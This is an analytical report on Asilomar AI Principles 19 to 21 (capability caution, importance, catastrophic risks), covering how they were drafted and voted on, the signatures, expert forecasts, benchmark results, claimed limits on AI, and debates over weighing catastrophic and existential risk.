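# The Asilomar AI Principles on Capability Caution, Importance and Catastrophic Risks (Principles 19 to 21)

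## The three sentences and how they were written

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and manage artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of Beneficial AI 2017, a conference held from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, organised the conference. More than 100 people attended by invitation, including AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers, philosophers and several technology investors. Three of the principles concern how far AI might go and how people should prepare for it: Principle 19 covers the limits of what AI can do, Principle 20 covers its importance, and Principle 21 covers its dangers.

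*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) sets out the programme. Friday was mostly about economics, Saturday about human-level AI and what might come after it, and Sunday morning about law, policy and ethics. Friday and Saturday also had two-hour breakout sessions after lunch. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director took part, counted 150 participants. FLI named slightly more than 150 people in total under its group photograph and in its list of those missing from it. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) puts attendance at over 1,000, which matches neither record and is perhaps due to confusion with the signatures that came afterwards.

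The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides its 23 principles into three groups: "Research Issues" (1 to 5), "Ethics and Values" (6 to 18) and "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23). Principles 19 to 21 open the last group, followed by Principle 22, on AI systems that improve or copy themselves, and Principle 23, which reserves superintelligence for the common good.

### The wording

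Principle 19, headed "Capability Caution", consists of a reason followed by advice: "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future ..." A capability is what an AI system can do, as distinct from what people use it for or whether it is safe.

Principle 20, "Importance", is the claim that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on ...", followed by an instruction that it "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources", meaning in proportion to that change.

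Principle 21, "Risks", reads: "Risks posed by AI systems, especially catastrophic or existential risks ..."

FLI attached no definitions to the list, so this report defines two terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. AGI does not appear in the 23 principles, although one of the Saturday panels discussed what would follow "if we succeed in building human-level AGI". Superintelligence appears only in Principle 23. "Advanced AI" in Principle 20 could mean AGI, superintelligence, or something much closer to the systems of 2017.

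A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Principle 21 emphasizes both with the word "especially", but it covers all risks posed by AI systems, including those from a faulty self-driving car.

The verbs in the three sentences differ in force. Principle 19 uses "should", Principle 20 uses "could" for its claim and "should" for its instruction, and Principle 21 uses "must", which otherwise appears only in Principle 13, on personal data and liberty, and Principle 22. The duty to deal with risks is therefore worded more firmly than the duty to keep an open mind about capabilities. But the effort has to match the "expected impact", so a reader who thinks that impact negligible can accept the "must" while doing almost nothing.

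The word "could" also commits signatories to little. Someone who gives a profound change a one per cent chance can sign Principle 20, as can someone who thinks it nearly certain. Principle 19 is also weaker than some early readers took it to be. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) says that Principles 19 and 20 describe AI's potential to transform life on Earth as "unlimited". Neither principle does so, and Principle 19 warns only against confidently assuming an upper limit, which is compatible with there being one. The technology site Gizmodo also overstated Principle 19 when it paraphrased it as a rule never to underestimate artificial superintelligence, which the principle does not mention.

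None of the three principles makes clear who should act. Principle 19 is the only one of the 23 in which "we" is the subject of the instruction, and it doesn't specify whether "we" means the signatories, AI researchers or everybody. Principle 20 uses the passive voice, so it doesn't identify who should plan for and manage advanced AI. Principle 21 requires that risks "be subject to" planning and mitigation, but the only agents it names are the AI systems that pose the risks. The drafters did name responsible groups elsewhere. Principle 5 puts a duty on "Teams developing AI systems", and Principle 9 puts a responsibility on designers and builders. A government and a company could both endorse Principles 20 and 21 while each expects the other to do the planning and pay for it.

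None of the three sentences sets a deadline, a level of ability or danger at which a duty begins, or a test an outsider could use to establish a breach. Principle 22 is a little more specific, since it describes the systems it covers as those "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to rapid growth. Gizmodo pointed out at the time that the full list had no provision for enforcement or updating, and that a developer who ignored it would face no consequences.

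### From a long list to a vote

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the drafting in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The post is dated 18 January 2017, but FLI has rewritten it since. It now says the principles have "since become one of the most influential sets of governance principles", which nobody could have written that month, and *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes sentences from the post that are no longer in it. The post gives the following sequence of steps.

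1. Before the meeting the organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how society should manage the technology. They cut this down to a set of principles by looking for overlaps and for things they could simplify.
2. They surveyed the people who were coming, asked for improvements and additional principles, and revised the list heavily in the light of the answers.
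3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They added several principles, reworded others, and in some cases produced competing versions of the same principle.
4. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. The final list consists of the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

The first step already favoured common ground. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, said that FLI had done "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, such as those from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE. The breakout groups had the same aim, meeting to discuss "what basic principles we could all agree on", according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter.

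Even with a 90% threshold, 15 of 150 voters could reject a principle and it would still pass. Different people could also reject different principles. If up to 10% rejected each of Principles 19, 20 and 21, then up to 30% may have rejected at least one, so the rule guarantees only that 70% supported all three. Across the full list, every participant could have rejected something, since 23 times 10% is more than 100%. Agreement was surely much broader than this worst case, because people who dislike one such principle tend to dislike related ones. But FLI's account gives no tallies for single principles, so it doesn't show whether Principle 19 passed with 90% or 99%.

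The vote is still meaningful because the attendees included prominent AI researchers who had been publicly sceptical about superintelligence. It was not certain in 2017 that 90% of such a group would approve the words "catastrophic or existential risks".

The vote measured support for particular sentences, and a rule of this kind influences how those sentences are worded. If a breakout group had proposed a version of Principle 21 that included a spending figure or made companies responsible, each added detail would have given some participants a new reason to vote against it. A version that 11% of participants rejected would have failed, while a vaguer one that 5% rejected would have passed. The rule therefore probably favored words like "strong", "could" and "commensurate", which people with very different expectations can interpret in their own way. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed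 the principles, agreed with Principle 19 as written but objected to what it seemed to imply about the near future.

Participants knew about this trade-off. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher, told Conn (2017), in *Joshua Greene Interview*, that the challenge was to be general enough for some kind of agreement, yet specific enough that the principles were "not just completely empty". He thought that "wiggle room for interpretation" was unavoidable, and that good principles identify what people have to balance. He also argued for settling on general wording early. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would end up with the most powerful AI, so nobody yet had a strong selfish reason to reject a norm that might later bind them. Greene compared this to the "veil of ignorance", the thought experiment in which people choose fair rules without knowing what position they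 will occupy.

He was thinking mainly of the principles on sharing AI's benefits, and the argument is good for those. It is weaker for Principles 20 and 21. Once a company knows it has a selfish interest, a norm is useful to the extent that others can point to it and say who has broken it, and they can't do that with these two sentences.

Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, a blog post that the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander published in February 2017, gives the most vivid description of the session. The conference discouraged reports of who said what, so he described his impressions without naming anyone. He wrote that participants at a lunch session were supposed to discuss the draft principles, perhaps change the wording, and decide which ones they supported. He called most of the drafts "generic platitudes", such as the idea that the benefits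 of AI should go to everybody. Watching "a bunch of geniuses" debate them reminded him of sensory deprivation experiments, in which people with too little to perceive begin to hallucinate. At some of his friends' tables people rolled their eyes, and at others they became deeply invested. His own table, moderated by a Harvard philosophy professor, reached what looked in hindsight like the obviously correct answer, while other tables, by his girlfriend's account, "did everything short of come to blows".

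Alexander's two observations are hard to reconcile, because people rarely come close to blows over platitudes. Gizmodo also reported that the discussions were often contentious. Participants may have disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, how dangerous it would be and who should deal with it, but approved sentences that did not require them to settle those questions. This is a guess, though it fits the expected effect of the 90% rule. Alexander's example was Principle 14, on shared benefit, and he did not say which other drafts he had in mind. Principle 19 is less of a platitude than Principle 14, since someone confident that AI will stop short of human ability could coherently reject it.

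Alexander also wrote in the same post that the conference did a great job of making it common knowledge that everyone thought research on AI alignment (getting an AI's goals to match what people want) was valuable, in a manner "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was commenting on the whole event, including the applause for talks about "breaking the taboo" on safety research, and not on the vote on the principles, in which participants were at least asked what they thought. The remark still bears on how to read that vote. Participants filled in the final survey at the end of a process designed to find agreement, after they and their colleagues had seen agreement applauded, and some of them may have been readier to say yes than they would have been alone.

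### Release and signatures

The principles were released about six months before 11 August 2017, the date on FLI's page for them, which some readers will take for the release date. *Should we hook up AI to our brains?* (Boyle, 2017) reported on 30 January that hundreds of people had signed. A day later, *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2017) gave the count as over 1,500, and Hibbard's reply to the "recently published" principles is dated 1 February.

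The same FLI page shows 5,720 signatures at the top and, further down, an older count of 3,542, made up of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) gives a total of more than 3,800 by August 2018. Its list of signatories includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Jeff Dean of Google, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

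The State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution of the state legislature, divides the 5,720 into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia". "Leaders" is too strong a word for the second group, since FLI calls them "Other Endorsers" and its newsletter had invited "concerned citizens" to join. Researchers made up about 38% of the nearly 2,300 names that Gizmodo reported in the early weeks and about 31% of the later total, so the list grew mainly through people outside the field.

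These signatures are weaker evidence of support for Principles 19 to 21 than the vote at Asilomar, where participants judged each principle separately. A signatory endorses all 23 at once, so someone who cared only about privacy or autonomous weapons could not sign for those principles without also endorsing the ones on longer-term issues.

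## Principle 19: no strong assumptions about how capable AI can become

Defenders of Principle 19 usually add a conclusion about planning to its reason and its advice. Written out, their argument has four steps:

1. Experts disagree about how capable AI can become.
2. While experts disagree, nobody should be confident that AI will stop at a particular level.
3. A plan that works only if AI stops at that level depends on such confidence.
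4. Plans should therefore also cover AI that is far more capable than today's.

The participants at Asilomar voted on the statement that there is no consensus and on the advice to avoid strong assumptions, but not on the conclusion about planning. Disagreement among experts is a reasonable but not decisive reason for doubt, because one side may have much better evidence. Since the advice rests on disagreement, the stated reason for caution would disappear if researchers came to agree on an upper limit to AI capabilities, even for bad reasons.

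The conclusion about planning also needs an argument that preparing for very capable AI is important enough, or takes few enough resources, to be worthwhile. People sensibly leave unlikely cases out of their plans when covering them would take a lot of resources.

### Three claims that readers ran together

The text of Principle 19 supports the modest claim that we should not assume a ceiling on AI capabilities. A month after the conference, FLI published a stronger claim in *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), which said that until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". Dan Weld thought the principle hinted that superhuman AI is coming soon.

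Neither of the other claims follows from the modest one. A hiker who doesn't know how deep a river is shouldn't assume it is shallow, but has no reason to think it bottomless. "There is no upper limit" is also a strong assumption about upper limits, so the principle, read strictly, applies to it too. Conn probably meant the statement as a rule for planning, not as a belief. That is easier to defend, but nobody can follow the rule literally, because no safety measure would work against a system that can do anything.

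The principle also doesn't imply anything about dates. Someone could think both that AI has no upper limit and that superhuman AI is 200 years away. The Future of Life Institute also placed the principle under "Longer-term Issues", which counts against Weld's reading. Still, he understandably read it as a prediction, since the conference had spent most of a day on human-level AI and what might follow.

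Weld's main worry was that talk of imminent superhuman AI was, as he told Conn, "a distraction from what are likely to be much bigger, more important" problems nearer at hand. He was more concerned about job loss, and the need for guaranteed health care, education and a basic income, than about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He also worried more about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than about a system deciding to do so by itself.

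This objection could be right even if Weld read too much into the sentence, because a modest statement can still lead people to work on the wrong things. But he gave no evidence that this one had. The dangers in his own examples, terrorists using AI and AI replacing jobs, also depend on what AI systems can do. Someone who assumed a low limit on AI capabilities would underestimate both, so Weld had his own reasons to want the principle.

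### Why the signatories agreed

Conn found that the researchers she interviewed generally accepted the principle, but for different reasons. Stefano Ermon of Stanford University cited the poor record of prediction, saying that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present, so it is "better to play it safe". But some predictions have overestimated progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues quote him in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) as a forerunner of today's claims about human-level AI. Ermon's reason therefore counts against confident predictions of when AI will reach a given capability, as well as confident claims about its limits.

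Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, based his argument on cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require). He told Conn (2017), in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, that researchers in both fields assume the worst case by default, and that people working on AI safety should likewise assume that AI "will become maximally capable". He added, "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape."

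The comparison with cryptography is looser than it sounds, because cryptographers plan for strong attackers but seldom for unlimited ones. They typically assume that an attacker knows the encryption method and has large but finite computing power. An attacker with infinite computing power could try every key and break nearly all the encryption in everyday use. Worst-case planning is useful to cryptographers because they specify how strong the attacker may be, whereas assuming that AI will be "maximally capable" sets no such limit.

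Whether a mistaken worst-case plan leaves people "in great shape" depends on what they did to prepare. Better methods for testing AI systems would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. But if governments delayed medical AI for ten years because they feared abilities it turned out never to have, patients would die without any gain in safety. A false alarm can therefore do serious harm if delay is a large part of the preparation. Yampolskiy's other views make this harm hard to ignore. In the same interview, he doubted that humans could keep control of superintelligent systems at all, and hoped that his work might "buy us a bit more time".

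He also said of human-level AI that it is "impossible to over-prepare for it". He was commenting on Principle 20, whose word "commensurate" implies that preparation can be out of proportion. His argument holds for measures that need few resources or have other benefits. For other measures, someone has to weigh the resources needed against the chance that AI becomes that capable.

Two IBM researchers had almost the opposite motive. Guruduth Banavar, a vice president of IBM Research, told Conn that he didn't want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". He understood intelligence as processing information from all possible sources to predict the future and adapt to it, and he thought it entirely possible that machines could do this. His remark confuses assuming a limit with imposing one. Principle 19 concerns only what people assume, and a government that assumes AI has no natural limit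 might want a legal limit for that reason.

Francesca Rossi had in mind AI that augments people instead of replacing them, and saw no upper limit to how far people and AI together could improve decisions and solve problems. Yampolskiy was talking about AI as a possible danger to people, so he and Rossi could both sign the principle while wanting nearly opposite things from it.

### A Chinese version that reverses the advice

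The website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's computer science department has the Future of Life Institute's English text of the principles, with a Chinese translation below each one. The Chinese version of Principle 19 says roughly that we should avoid assumptions that set the upper limit of AI's future capabilities too high, but that there is no consensus on this yet.

The Chinese translation changes the meaning of this principle. In academic English, a strong assumption is one that claims a lot, whether the limit it assumes is high or low. The translator used *guogao* (过高), which usually means "too high". A charitable reader might take it as "excessive", which would be closer to the English, but "too high" is the natural sense next to a word for an upper limit. Someone who reads only the Chinese could conclude that the signatories were warning against hype.

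The translator also moved the mention of a lack of consensus, which in English is the reason for the advice. In Chinese it follows a "but", so the advice itself seems disputed, although at least 90% of participants had supported it.

The Shanghai copy does not name a translator or indicate whether its wording comes from FLI's own Chinese page, which FLI links to. This evidence does not justify blaming FLI for the reversal or treating the Chinese sentence as something the signatories approved.

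### What researchers expected in 2016

The best evidence of expert opinion at the time is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The survey's central question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

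In the combined forecast, this had a 10% chance of happening within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years. Individual answers varied widely. The 50% point was 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Seniority and number of citations didn't predict respondents' answers.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. The two questions are logically similar, but the 50% date was 122 years away for occupations and 45 years away for tasks.

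This supports the premise of Principle 19. Arguably, even an apparent consensus would have deserved little trust if a change of wording can move a forecast by 77 years. However, the survey was about timing, which is only indirect evidence about how capable AI can become. Respondents who expected AI never to match humans could show it only by giving low probabilities for every date. Most respondents also doubted that superhuman AI would quickly follow human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of first surpassing them.

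### Test scores since then

Recent test scores show the risk of inferring a limit on AI's capabilities from what it cannot yet do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a run verified by ARC Prize and reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

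Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning across many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, they reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. It also reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

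Later scores showed within two years that the early ones were not signs of a limit, and within eight months in the case of ARC-AGI-3. A low first score on a new benchmark is weak evidence of a limit because test makers usually choose tasks that current models fail.

The rises don't show that AI capability has no ceiling. Every benchmark has a maximum score, and a model that reaches it may still have a limit that the test is too easy to reveal. Scores that rise quickly can also level off later. The Remote Labor Index is the hardest of the three to dismiss as artificial, because clients had paid for the projects, but even the best-scoring AI fell below a professional's standard on nearly three fifths of them.

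### Limits that people have argued for or proved

Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions, but people can still argue for a limit or prove one. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists dozens of results, including undecidability (some well-defined questions have no general method of solution) and physical limits on inference. But many such results apply to people too, so they don't keep AI at or below the human level. For example, neither a program nor a human can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop running.

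Van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove a limit that would do exactly that. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what humans do in different situations and can use any machine learning method, present or future. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that has a reasonable chance of satisfying

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a human might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the length of the description of the situation. The formula means that the program picks a human-like behaviour more often than random choice would, by a margin ε(n) that must not shrink too fast as n grows. This is a very low bar. The proof that no feasible method can clear it runs as follows:

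1. Take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and knows that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to determine which. An earlier proof by Shuichi Hirahara established that this is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow astronomically with the size of the input.
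2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Run it on those samples and test the resulting programs on fresh ones.
3. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, none exists. The method has solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
4. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems that companies build in the next few decades are "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that current systems seem human-like only because people don't test them rigorously enough.

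In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto located the error in step 2. He points out that Dr Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, make legal moves. A method could exploit such structure and still fail on arbitrary patterns, so the proof shows only that some patterns are unlearnable, which computer scientists already knew.

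Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would also imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, is intractable, though neural networks learned to do this years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. He does not claim to have proved that human-level AI is possible. A repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the way particular learning methods suit particular kinds of data.

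*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) points out that physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. Someone who thinks that no physical process could feasibly do this has to believe either that an exponentially unlikely event happened here, or that a widely held assumption about which problems are hard to compute is false. This is a strong reason to doubt any proof that human-level ability is out of reach, though it doesn't show that current methods will achieve it.

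Even a sound version of the proof would not address much of Principle 19, because Dr Ingenia's task is to imitate people. A system could be far more capable than people in most fields while behaving nothing like them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, had surpassed human players at the board game Go by 2017, and it didn't have to play as they do.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical case for limits. In their 2025 essay, and in a later guide to it on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly but slowly. Most of the limits they describe lie outside AI systems, in the time that people, organisations and laws take to adapt, so their argument doesn't depend on capabilities reaching a ceiling. They report that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer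 than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the essay's distinction between capability and power, under which an AI system can be very capable while people and organisations keep control of it.

Most of this argument is compatible with Principle 19, but it challenges the step from capability to planning. If it is right, how much a very capable system changes the world would depend on how people deploy it. Critics doubt that the slow start will last. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

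Narayanan and Kapoor do predict a ceiling in two areas: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either, especially teams with simple software. They argue that much of the error in forecasting is irreducible. Extra computation gives a decisive advantage in chess, but a skilled forecasting team can already extract almost all the useful information from the available data.

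Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a rival forecast of rapid progress to superintelligence. He replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the maximum possible accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability was never only biological, since it includes the tools people use, among them AI. That is a fair point about humans, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because if the human team can use the best AI available, AI wins only when the people on the team add nothing. The version with "simple" tools is much better, since a forecasting tournament could refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

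## Principles 20 and 21: care and mitigation in proportion to the stakes

Principle 20 describes advanced AI as a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth" without specifying how profound. In *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, Conn (2017) compared advanced AI with the deliberate use of fire, the invention of farming and the industrial revolution, and wrote that many people expect it to "tower over these achievements".

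Those are landmarks of human history, whereas the history of life goes back billions of years and includes the first cells and the first animals. Guruduth Banavar of IBM told Conn that humans gained their power over the world through intelligence, which is a reason to use the longer scale. But he expected the change to come from people working with AI on problems such as health and education, and he thought autonomous AI was "too far out". Yampolskiy told her that the design of human-level AI would be the most impactful event in human history. Principle 20 is compatible with both views, because a change can be profound whether it is very good or very bad.

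The word "could" in Principle 20 makes it hard to work out how much care people should take. Suppose one signatory gives a profound change a 1% chance and another gives it 90%. If care should be in proportion to the size of the change, both should take the same amount. If it should be in proportion to the size of the change discounted by its probability, the second should take 90 times as much as the first. The principle's instruction doesn't mention probability, which favours the first reading. But nobody could apply that reading generally, because almost any new technology transforms life on Earth in some imaginable scenario.

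Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who was then a guest professor in Berlin, objected that the sentence would fit any technology that changes society. He tried it on the steam engine, social media, the Internet and fire, and said that people had failed to plan properly for the last three. But he thought that whatever applies to groundbreaking technologies in general also applies to AI, so he was not rejecting the principle. A rule that people have broken with one technology after another is probably worth repeating for the next one. His examples also suggest a more troubling problem, which is that people seldom foresee what a technology will do early enough to plan for it. Stefano Ermon, who thought that AI deserved very careful thought, also admitted that "it's hard to plan for it".

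Kay Firth-Butterfield, the director of AI-Austin.org, objected to the word "advanced". She expected AI to bring profound change before it was advanced, so planning had to start earlier. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave the self-driving car as an example of the danger from what he called "dumb AI". The car doesn't know that it is driving, and people who watch videos of its accidents overestimate its intelligence and are surprised that it doesn't brake. Selman expected this risk to go away as machines improved. If he was right, some harms come mainly from less capable systems, and a plan that covered only advanced AI would miss them. The objection is sound, but it weakens the principle only a little, because "advanced" is undefined and Firth-Butterfield could read it as including the systems that concerned her.

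The people Conn interviewed had different ideas of what the planning would involve. Selman wanted scientists to discuss safety guidelines and didn't think everybody on Earth needed to worry. Anca Dragan, who works on robots at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted researchers to reconsider how they define the problem. They usually design an AI agent to maximise some measure of success and assume that someone can specify that measure exactly. Even experts find this difficult, and the agent's solution is sometimes an unpleasant surprise. Dragan's proposal is a research programme that a few laboratories could start at once, which is much more definite than the "care and resources" in the principle.

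### Probability times loss

Principle 21 is more exact, because "expected" has a technical meaning in statistics. On the usual reading, the expected impact of a risk is the sum

E = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

where each L is a possible loss and each p is its probability. An AI system with a 1 in 10 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 has an expected impact of 5 + 10 = 15 deaths. The less likely outcome contributes twice as much to the total.

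Two researchers defended the principle on these grounds in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017). Yampolskiy said that even a small probability of existential risk matters a great deal "once multiplied by all the people it will affect". Selman was "quite certain" that the probability is "not zero", and concluded that at least part of the AI community should take the risk seriously.

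But "not zero" covers a wide range of probabilities. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 1 in 100 million chance means an expected loss of 80. Someone could agree with Selman and still not know whether AI deserves as much effort as preventing a world war or only as much as repairing a bridge.

Patrick Lin objected to the sum using the smaller of these probabilities. He imagined a catastrophe, from AI or an asteroid, that would affect everyone and had a probability of 0.000001%, or 1 in 100 million. He told Conn that in such cases "these large numbers are going to break the formula every time". But the formula still gives a usable answer, an expected loss of 80 lives. American government agencies usually value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing the whole risk would be worth about $800 million, which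 the world could easily afford.

The result is very different if the sum includes people who might live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10^16 lives. He considered his assumptions conservative because they left out space colonisation and minds that run on computers. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes the passage at the start of a series of posts arguing that such estimates are inflated. Bostrom was calculating the value of reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is the same as Lin's probability. Multiplied by 10^16, it gives an expected loss of 100 million lives. At $10 million per life, preventing that loss would be worth several times what the whole world produces in a year.

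Lin's worry therefore depends on whose lives people count, which Principle 21 does not specify. Counting all possible future people fits longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are a key moral priority. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments should not base policy on that count, because it would lead them to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, and most voters would refuse.

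Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments spending a lot to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. More than half of the total comes from Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century, and they acknowledge that the AI estimates are the most speculative of the three.

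Lin also asked whether "commensurate" should track the probability of a harm, the amount of damage, or the product of the two. Tracking probability alone would direct most effort to frequent, minor accidents, while tracking damage alone would put extinction first however unlikely it was. "Expected impact" suggests the product, but Lin asked whether that is a good guide when the odds are tiny. He complained in the same interview that Principles 1 and 14 are tacitly based on judging actions only by their results, which leaves out rights and duties. The complaint seems to apply even better to Principle 21. A company that exposes millions of people to a small risk of death without asking them may wrong them even if the expected number of deaths is low.

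### Effort that follows its usefulness

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, thought the principle was based on the wrong measure. He told Conn that attention should be proportional to "the expected usefulness of the attention", not to the size of the risk. The principle leaves out tractability, which is how much a problem shrinks for a given amount of effort.

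Suppose that risk A has an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and that a further million dollars would cut it by 0.1%, saving one life. Risk B has an expected loss of 100 lives, and the same money would cut it by 5%, saving five. Dividing $11 million in strict proportion to expected loss would put ten million into A and one million into B. If every million did as much good as the first, this would save 15 lives, while putting all of it into B, where it does the most good, would save 55.

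Soares was right about this, though tractability is hard to judge in advance. A problem may look hopeless because nobody has worked on it, and some early spending on A might be worthwhile just to find out whether it is tractable. The wording of Principle 21 allows the reading Soares wanted, since "their expected impact" could refer to the mitigation efforts instead of the risks, but neither he nor Lin read it that way.

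Soares also proposed a replacement. In it, he claims that machines able to learn and plan across many real-world domains at least as well as people pose "enormous global accident risks" if people mishandle their development. He therefore calls for "extraordinary care", and for strong, trusting relations between parts of the AI research community, so that researchers don't feel pressure to rush or cut corners on safety.

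This version specifies the systems it covers, the kind of danger and something to do about it. But it addresses accidents, not deliberate misuse, and doesn't mention tractability, his biggest concern about the original. It would probably have had more trouble reaching 90% agreement at Asilomar. Dan Weld endorsed Principle 21 but was uneasy even about its "implicit premise" that AI has a significant probability of posing an existential risk, and Soares's version states something close to that outright.

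Weld thought the immediate danger of a system depends less on its intelligence than on its autonomy, meaning what it has the power to do and what constrains it. Knight Capital's automated trading system lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, which is much more intelligent, "hasn't and can't hurt anyone". Capability alone is therefore a poor guide to expected impact, but it still matters because people tend to give more autonomy to systems that can do more. Weld also wanted more work on machine learning systems that can explain what they have learned, so that a doctor could ask why a program recommends a treatment. By Soares's standard, this work is a good candidate for funding because it would be useful long before AGI and necessary for trusting AGI later.

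### How likely a risk has to be

The philosopher Huw Price proposed that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) was responding to an editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Seven people died, and Price argued that a danger to eight billion people calls for a much stricter standard. He suggested commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that threatens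 the species. Lin's hypothetical risk of 1 in 100 million is below that bound.

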